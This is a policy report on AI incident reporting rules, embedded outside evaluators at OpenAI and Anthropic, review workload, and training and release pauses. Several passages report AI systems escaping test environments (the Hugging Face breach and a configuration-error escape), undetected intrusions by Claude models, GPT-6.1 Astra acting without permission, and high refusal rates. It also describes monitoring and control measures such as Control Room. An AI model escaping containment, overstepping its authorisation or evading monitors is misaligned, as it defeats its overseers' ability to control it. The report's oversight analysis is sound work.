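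### What developers must report by law

The EU, California and New York have adopted rules for reporting serious AI incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU deadlines below come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers choose to sign.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline as adopted |
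|---|---|---|
| EU (Code of Practice, 2025) | Signatories with the most capable models, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California (SB 53, in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
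| New York (RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |

The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or determines that one has occurred. If the EU's five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, and it disclosed the breach publicly four days earlier. But Claude's intrusions went unnoticed for up to three months, during which no deadline would have started. A developer that never reviews its old test runs may find nothing to report, so a reporting rule works best alongside a duty to monitor.

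The definitions also leave gaps. California's law covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that steals data from a company without hurting anyone might not meet either definition. Dangerous advice about a heater would not meet either one if the customer decided not to follow it, although near misses like this are often the least harmful way to learn about a fault.

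These reports go to governments, and none of the three sets of rules requires a developer to warn competitors whose models may have the same fault. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, which may help researchers spot trends but will arrive too late for anyone dealing with an active problem. A government office that receives two similar reports could warn others much sooner, if it has the staff to notice the connection and permission to share it.

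California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and the incidents may vary widely in severity, but if the number is roughly right, the public had heard about only a small part of what went wrong.

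### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can also find one another's failures before an incident occurs. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following the developer's instructions when those conflicted with a user's request, but OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini generally resisted jailbreaks better. On questions designed to test whether a model invents facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong.

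Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as requests about drugs or weapons. Every model from either company except o3 was sycophantic to some extent.

Both companies published results that favoured the other's models, which is reassuring because each had an incentive to make its rival look worse. But developers build tests around the behaviour and software of their own models, which makes exact comparisons unreliable. Neither company saw the other's training data or internal monitoring, so each could learn little about why the other's models behaved as they did or how the other's staff used them.

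METR, an outside organisation, led the closest thing to a successor. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. This helps readers, who can't tell from a blacked-out passage whether it contains a trade secret or the main evidence.

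METR has also published criticism of a developer that gave it access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

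### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal models and records. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, as Anthropic already had. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

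The details below come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the published terms at length.

| Assessor | Scope and length | Payment | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI could detect it; six people for four months | Paid | Two reports, subject to redaction |
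| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Findings, except results about internal-only models |
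| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Paid | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Depending on the assessment, the outside evaluators can use unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records. This access could reveal things that tests of a finished product can't. For example, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, outsiders need access to internal records to find out whether the developer trained it to pass.

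OpenAI has agreed not to remove information from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. It may still remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how this affects what readers can check. These terms are better than those OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute (2025) for testers who examined its models before release. Those testers needed approval to publish results from that testing, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards.

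The terms are stricter for information from employees. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, although it can ask for others. It can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as logs, before it could report this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

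Critics say this falls far short of an employee's access. The assessors lacked access to internal Slack messages, and Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She told the US public broadcaster NPR that such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's pledge.

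OpenAI had recently dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers. Mowshowitz says the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outside evaluators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other staff more cautious about what they tell evaluators, even those they have permission to meet.

The narrow scope may matter more than Slack. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, but it will examine only a single training run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, so it may still find problems that OpenAI did not think to look for.

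OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The planned follow-up with Transluce, which would cover how test results affect model release decisions, is some evidence that it will. But the current agreements do not meet Altman's pledge and are closer to specialist audits on subjects the company agreed to in advance.

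### How Anthropic's arrangements compare

Anthropic gave METR much broader access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

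Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Because METR can examine Anthropic's practices, it could check whether the company had retested a system when company policy required it. None of the four assessors at OpenAI has that task.

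Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in that tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Anthropic chooses its evaluators in every tier, and OpenAI also chooses its own.

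An earlier METR investigation shows how much redactions can remove. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and in November it concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic had a right to remove non-public information from the report, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

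Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because a safety report that speeds up the industry could increase the risks it describes. But a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and the public would be unable to tell the difference.

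METR's access was still worth having because it allowed a check that nobody could have made from outside. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

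Some disputes over redactions would be easier to resolve if a third party could read the full evidence. OpenAI says its board's safety committee will see its assessors' complete reports and can question the assessors directly. That is a useful check on managers, but the committee is still part of OpenAI. A government body such as CAISI or AISI would be more independent, and could confirm that a redaction hides a trade secret without revealing the secret.

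## Measuring whether review keeps pace with deployment

Assessors can review only a limited number of systems in a year, however much access they get. Whether that is enough depends on how often new systems arrive, how much work each review takes and how many teams are available.

### Calculating the load

*Review load* combines these three numbers:

review load = (releases per week × weeks of work per review) / number of teams

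At a load of 1, the teams have just enough time to review everything. Above 1, unreviewed releases pile up.

Suppose the developer of the retailer's assistant releases a new model every seven weeks, and a full review takes one team ten weeks. With one team, the load is 10/7, or 1.43. The developer releases about 7.4 models a year and the team reviews 5.2, so the backlog grows by about two reviews a year. With two teams, the load is 0.71, and they can keep up.

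With one team, each model waits three weeks longer than the one before. The eighth model comes out in week 49, but the team can't start reviewing it until week 70 and finishes in week 80. By then people have used the model for 31 weeks, and the developer has released four more. The team could stop the queue from growing by skipping models that a newer one has replaced, but then about two models a year would never get a review, even if some customers kept using them.

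A load below 1 doesn't guarantee a prompt review either. If releases come exactly every seven weeks and reviews take exactly ten, two teams never keep a model waiting. Real schedules are less tidy. In a standard model of a queue, where releases come at random times and the length of reviews varies widely around ten weeks, the average wait with two teams is

10 weeks × load² / (1 − load²)

which comes to about 10 weeks. A third team would cut the wait to a little over one week. Each team would then be idle about half the time, which may look wasteful to a manager, but the idle time is what lets a team start at once when a release or an incident comes unexpectedly.

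### How shorter reviews hide a backlog

If the developer tells its one team to finish each review in five weeks, the load falls to 0.71, the same as if it had hired a second team. The queue disappears, but each model gets half as much review work.

| Arrangement | Load | Growth of the queue per year | Review work missing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, ten-week reviews | 1.43 | 2.2 reviews | 22 team-weeks |
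| One team, seven-week reviews | 1.00 | None | 22 team-weeks |
| One team, five-week reviews | 0.71 | None | 37 team-weeks |
| Two teams, ten-week reviews | 0.71 | None | None |

The last column compares the work done with the 74 team-weeks needed to review a year's releases. Seven-week reviews leave as much work undone as ten-week reviews, but they do so by omitting three weeks of work from every review rather than by leaving two models waiting for review.

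Suppose the ten-week review includes 30,000 tests without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. If a five-week review includes half as many tests, also without a failure, that limit rises to 1 in 5,000. But the team might instead keep all the quick tests and drop the slow ones, such as long conversations and interviews with staff, so the number of tests would hardly change.

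A reader should calculate the review workload from the time a stated standard of review requires, not the time the teams spent. Agreeing on the standard is difficult because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. But a developer can at least keep its own standard fixed for a year and announce any change to it.

### Figures to ask for

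Outsiders often can't calculate the load, because they don't know how many reviewers a developer has or what each review involves. They can still ask for figures that would reveal a backlog.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before review | Days from first use, including internal use, to a finished review | The average looks better if it leaves out systems that nobody has reviewed |
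| Share of findings still open | Unfixed findings divided by all findings, for each level of severity | It falls if reviewers find less or managers downgrade what they find |
| Time from first harm to detection | Days from the earliest harm, traced afterwards, to the day someone recognised it | It leaves out harm that nobody has detected |
| Depth of review | Tests and person-weeks, compared with the stated standard | Easy tests can make up the numbers |
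| Share of use covered | Share of conversations handled by versions that have had a full review | A small unreviewed share may include the riskiest uses |

The share of faults still open is best read alongside the number reported. If the retailer's reviewers report 40 faults in a year and staff fix 30, 25% are still open. The next year, the reviewers are busier and report only 20, of which staff fix 18. The open share has fallen to 10%, but perhaps only because the reviewers had less time to look.

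The time from first harm to detection has varied a lot in the incidents of 2026. The earliest intrusion by Claude models went undetected for about three months, and OpenAI took eight or nine days to connect its agents with the breach of Hugging Face.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how long an outside check takes. Its review of part of the February report came out on 8 May. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR wrote an updated review and said it would write another if the final changes affected its opinion. A team that plans for only one round of review will underestimate the work.

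METR's review of Anthropic's August report came on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Because the risk was low, the delay probably did little harm this time, but an early warning loses much of its value when the outside check comes 16 weeks after the date it covers.

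### How often new models arrive

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Between 9 June and early November 2026, the company released at least four more models (Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), or roughly one every five weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of Astra's predecessor.

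An interval of seven weeks is therefore realistic for a large developer, although a small model or a minor revision may need much less than ten weeks of review.

Public releases also leave out models that only the developer's staff use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October, or about one every six weeks. METR's work at the company took about 11 weeks, so at least one more model finished training before the assessment ended. The assessment covered the company's research as a whole, but if each model had needed a separate review of that length, about 1.8 new models would have arrived in the time one team took to review one.

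The amount of code to check has grown faster than the number of models. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, according to METR's (2026) analysis of company figures. METR cautions that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, METR estimates that researchers' output has more than doubled. Even if it isn't, reviewers have more to check, because badly written or long-winded code also takes time to review.

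### Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. If each model is a bigger advance on the last, reviewers also have more to learn about it.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had not released. It also had records of training efficiency, computing power, staff numbers and code, along with internal surveys and about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

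Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The unreleased models raised the estimate, which was 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5.

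METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae notes that this estimate is very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

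The index could exaggerate the change. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison.

This second caveat matters for a dispute about Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration if AI has plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company probably already had. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. If the earlier period was slow, though, progress could be twice as fast as in that period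 without being twice the fastest earlier rate. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

If METR's estimate is right, AI now progresses as much in six months as it used to in a year. To retest after the same amount of progress, a developer would have to halve the interval between tests, which doubles the load. In the example, the load on one team would rise from 1.43 to 2.86, so the developer would need three teams instead of two, and even those three would have almost no spare time.

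Not every review has to speed up this much. Tests of hacking ability go out of date quickly when models get better at code, but the retailer's tests of heater advice may not.

### How much reviewers can do

The outside assessments now under way at OpenAI range from six weeks for Transluce's first stage to four months for Apollo's team of six. There is little public information on how many such teams exist. METR was "investing heavily in hiring", according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It relies on donations instead of fees from developers, KSL reports. This protects its independence, but it also means that its capacity doesn't automatically grow with the industry.

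METR's *Featured Research* lists nine evaluations of particular models or groups of models in 2025, but only two in the first ten months of 2026. Over the same period, the number of broader studies rose from two to five, including the Hugging Face investigation and a joint assessment of four developers. Broader studies probably take more work than testing a single model, so the list doesn't show that METR is doing less, but fewer models now get an evaluation of their own.

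Rao and colleagues report that the practitioners at the NIST workshops had trouble hiring qualified experts and training existing staff. One complained that months can pass before a new employee starts work. If hiring takes four months, a developer that releases a model every seven weeks will release two more in the meantime. Participants also found long agent tasks especially expensive to monitor. It was also unclear when to stop re-evaluating an old model, which affects the workload because each version still in use may need more tests.

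Reviewers can also run out of tests long enough to measure the best models. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) said that the horizon for software tasks grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. When the record was 12 hours, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (Fox) warned that METR's tasks would soon be too short for the best models, because longer ones are increasingly expensive to build and check. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

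Suppose METR wants 50 new tasks and has three skilled people try each one to learn how long it takes. If each task takes two hours, that is 300 hours of work. If each takes a 40-hour working week, it is 6,000 hours, or about a year of work for three people. Because more capable models need to be tested on longer tasks, the work per review rises as models improve, unless several reviewers can share the same tasks.

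Something similar may have happened to Anthropic's own tests. wunan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the company's system cards described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, meaning models were near the top score. A saturated test is still quick to run, so a developer that keeps using it can finish reviews on time but learn very little about how much more the newest model can do.

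The International AI Safety Report had the same problem with its own schedule. It published its first edition in January 2025 and by October had concluded that one report a year could not keep up, so it added shorter updates between editions.

### What happened when a company doubled its code

Ordinary software development provides better evidence about what people do when they have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally checks before it is merged into the codebase. The company gave the researchers records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

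The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools. To account for company-wide changes, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By the end, it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

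The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the new ones were larger. If reviewers spent the same total time on them, each pull request got half as much attention as before. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect any of this. The effect was the same as in the earlier example of the five-week review, but here nobody decided to shorten the review.

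Yet quality did not visibly suffer. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. The old reviews may have been more thorough than necessary, or the automated reviewers may have made up the difference. But the reversal and fix rates reflect only faults that somebody noticed, and faults in code from the busiest months had the least time to appear before the study ended.

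The study covers one company, which was unusually keen on AI tools and put no limits on its engineers' use of them. For this reason, He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

The findings apply most directly to the code that AI developers write for themselves, including code for training and monitoring models, and less directly to reviewing a model's behaviour. A company can run automatic tests on faulty software and reverse the change in minutes, whereas a bad tendency in a model may appear only after months of use and have no single change as its cause. Flat reversal rates at a software company therefore offer little reassurance about models. The drift towards silent approval is more relevant to models, because it comes from busy people with a target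 to meet, and AI developers employ such people too.

### Using AI to review AI

Automated review reduces people's work per release. Suppose AI tools take over part of the ten-week review and leave four weeks of work for the team. The load on one team falls from 1.43 to 0.57. But somebody has to check what the tools report, including the false alarms. If checking takes another three weeks, the load rises to 1.

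The tools may also overlook the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, a human and an AI 5.1% of the time, and two AI reviewers 20.9% of the time.

Adding one AI reviewer to a group of human reviewers brings in a new and often useful perspective, since 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. A second and third AI reviewer add less. Three AI reviewers picked out 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only about 46% of the panel's specific criticisms.

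*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI conference. More than half found the AI reviews useful, and respondents rated them as more thorough than the human ones. But 49.4% thought the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed, though these figures reflect opinions rather than a count of missed errors.

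Neither study involved checking an AI system for dangerous behaviour, so the percentages don't carry over to that task, but the effect of shared blind spots does. Suppose three automated reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same answer only 0.8% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, all three miss the same 20%, and the second and third reviewers add expense without catching anything the first missed. A developer can measure how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap by planting known faults among ordinary conversations and recording which reviewers miss which ones.

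Automated reviewers also depend on how much a model reveals, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Reviewing output and understanding it

He and colleagues point out that code review both finds defects and spreads knowledge of the code among the people who work on it. An automated reviewer can take over much of the work of finding defects. But an engineer who approves a change without comment may not have learned how it works, and would then be less able to help when it breaks. The company's flat rate of reversals doesn't measure this loss of knowledge.

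The same is true of AI models. The retailer could have a classifier grade all 200,000 conversations a week and still not know why the assistant sometimes gives dangerous advice about heaters. An employee had to find the page on the repair forum.

More information doesn't always settle the question, either. METR had extraordinary access to Anthropic's data, but much of the evidence it found most useful had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

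One way to measure reviewers' understanding is to have them write down a prediction before each test. If they expect web access to double the rate of bad answers but the rate rises tenfold, they have misunderstood something, even if they catch every bad answer. OpenAI tested its understanding this way with forecasts from replayed conversations.

A developer could also report how many of its closed findings have a known cause. The suspected compiler fault in Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic never reproduced, would count as closed but unexplained. If the retailer closes 40 findings in a year and can explain 30 of them, it should retest the other ten first when the next model arrives.

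## Slowing deployment when review falls behind

When a developer has more findings than its staff can handle, it can hire reviewers, accept shallower reviews or slow down. Hiring takes months, and shallower reviews only hide the backlog, so slowing down is sometimes the only way to keep reviews at their original standard. The developer might just limit who gets a new system, or it might stop training the next one.

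### Five ways to slow down

| Measure | Evidence that should start it | Evidence that should end it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access, in which a small group gets the system first | A new capability, or tests that don't resemble the planned use | Enough use without serious failures to justify a larger group | Most customers wait, and a small group may never meet a rare failure |
| Restricted function | Severe findings concentrated in one tool or subject | Staff have fixed those findings and retested the function | People with legitimate uses for the function lose it |
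| Waiting period before a new use | Any model above a set level of capability | The time has passed and reviewers have found no serious problem | Safe models wait as long as dangerous ones |
| Withheld release | Severe findings across many functions, or worse results than the version in use | A new version passes the tests that the old one failed | Lost revenue and improvements |
| Paused training | An escape, or a model too dangerous for its training environment | Determined attempts to escape have failed, and small training runs show no problems | Idle staff and computers, and delays to safety research that needs the new model |

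A waiting period starts automatically, without anyone first having to prove that a model is dangerous. The other measures depend on someone reading and acting on the evidence, often with a release date approaching. OpenAI has removed some of that discretion from its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

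Before the measure begins, the developer should also write down the conditions for ending it, because once a pause is costing money, people will be tempted to decide that they have done enough.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time after its models got out of a restricted environment. After the breach of Hugging Face in July, it stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," the company wrote on 18 August, in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

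This pause was partly a precaution, because OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after tightening its security requirements, but still held back some smaller experiments. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to the company's research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing used by the models it covered.

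On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

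The conditions for ending the first pause evidently left a gap. A developer can complete a list of security measures and still miss one that wasn't on it, so it is safer to require that skilled attackers have tried to break out and failed. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out.

The company also built Control Room, a faster way to stop a model. The software that runs a research model must get permission from Control Room before the model can respond. If staff or a monitoring model has stopped the workload, Control Room denies permission. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, frontier research models can't respond until it works again.

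### What OpenAI held back from customers

OpenAI made two other decisions as precautions, based on test results. When it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it limited the model's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. More defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

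The company expected these safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". They could interrupt people defending their own systems, and even long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went ahead without asking permission, and used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

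Jain described a tradeoff between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. OpenAI said the decision to withhold it was separate from the September training pause. The company hopes to train later models from the same base, which would preserve some of the work. Customers probably lost little, because the version they already had, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old. Withholding a release is easiest to justify when the version already in use is safer, as it was here.

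### Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described three measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models, Scripps News reports. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the pause will last until Anthropic's classifiers get better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Finally, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research to make later ones more capable, though safety and security work is exempt.

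Amodei said the training delay was a precaution and did not follow a security incident, according to WPXI. The other two measures also look like precautions. Anthropic is using the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to better protect its model weights from theft. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will extend the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't check the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October share prospectus, and it probably didn't invent that delay, since a false statement there carries legal risk. But it also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers were still getting new models three weeks before the announcement.

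The essay does not describe any check on the 14-day rule either. METR's staff inside Anthropic could probably check it if the company logged which research jobs used each new model. Fourteen days is long enough for automated tests, but outside assessments like Transluce's or METR's take much longer.

### Unreleased models can still do harm

A model withheld from customers can still cause harm when the company uses it internally. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but the agents were running in an internal test.

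NDTV Profit, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models significantly more capable than anything the public can use. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. Employees may give the model access to code and research systems, or use it to build its successor. A developer that withholds a model because it failed review should therefore also restrict its own staff's use of it.

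Limiting access to a model can also fail. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced it and called it too dangerous for the public.

### How Anthropic weakened its pause pledge

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

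Anthropic had also weakened an earlier commitment. In 2023, it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a later revision.

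A company that will pause only if it has a lead is least likely to pause in a close race, when it is also under the most pressure to cut reviews short. Yet in November Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors to do the same. A voluntary policy is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do, since its managers can drop a promise in the next revision or be more cautious than the policy requires.

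### Amodei's legal waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to require some of these measures. In June 2026 he called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His November proposal, summarised in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), would require risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let an agency block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold but lacked matching safeguards.

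The proposal's waiting period would initially be "perhaps 60 to 90 days", and the agency could extend it. During the wait, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. A ten-week review would fit within 90 days but not 60.

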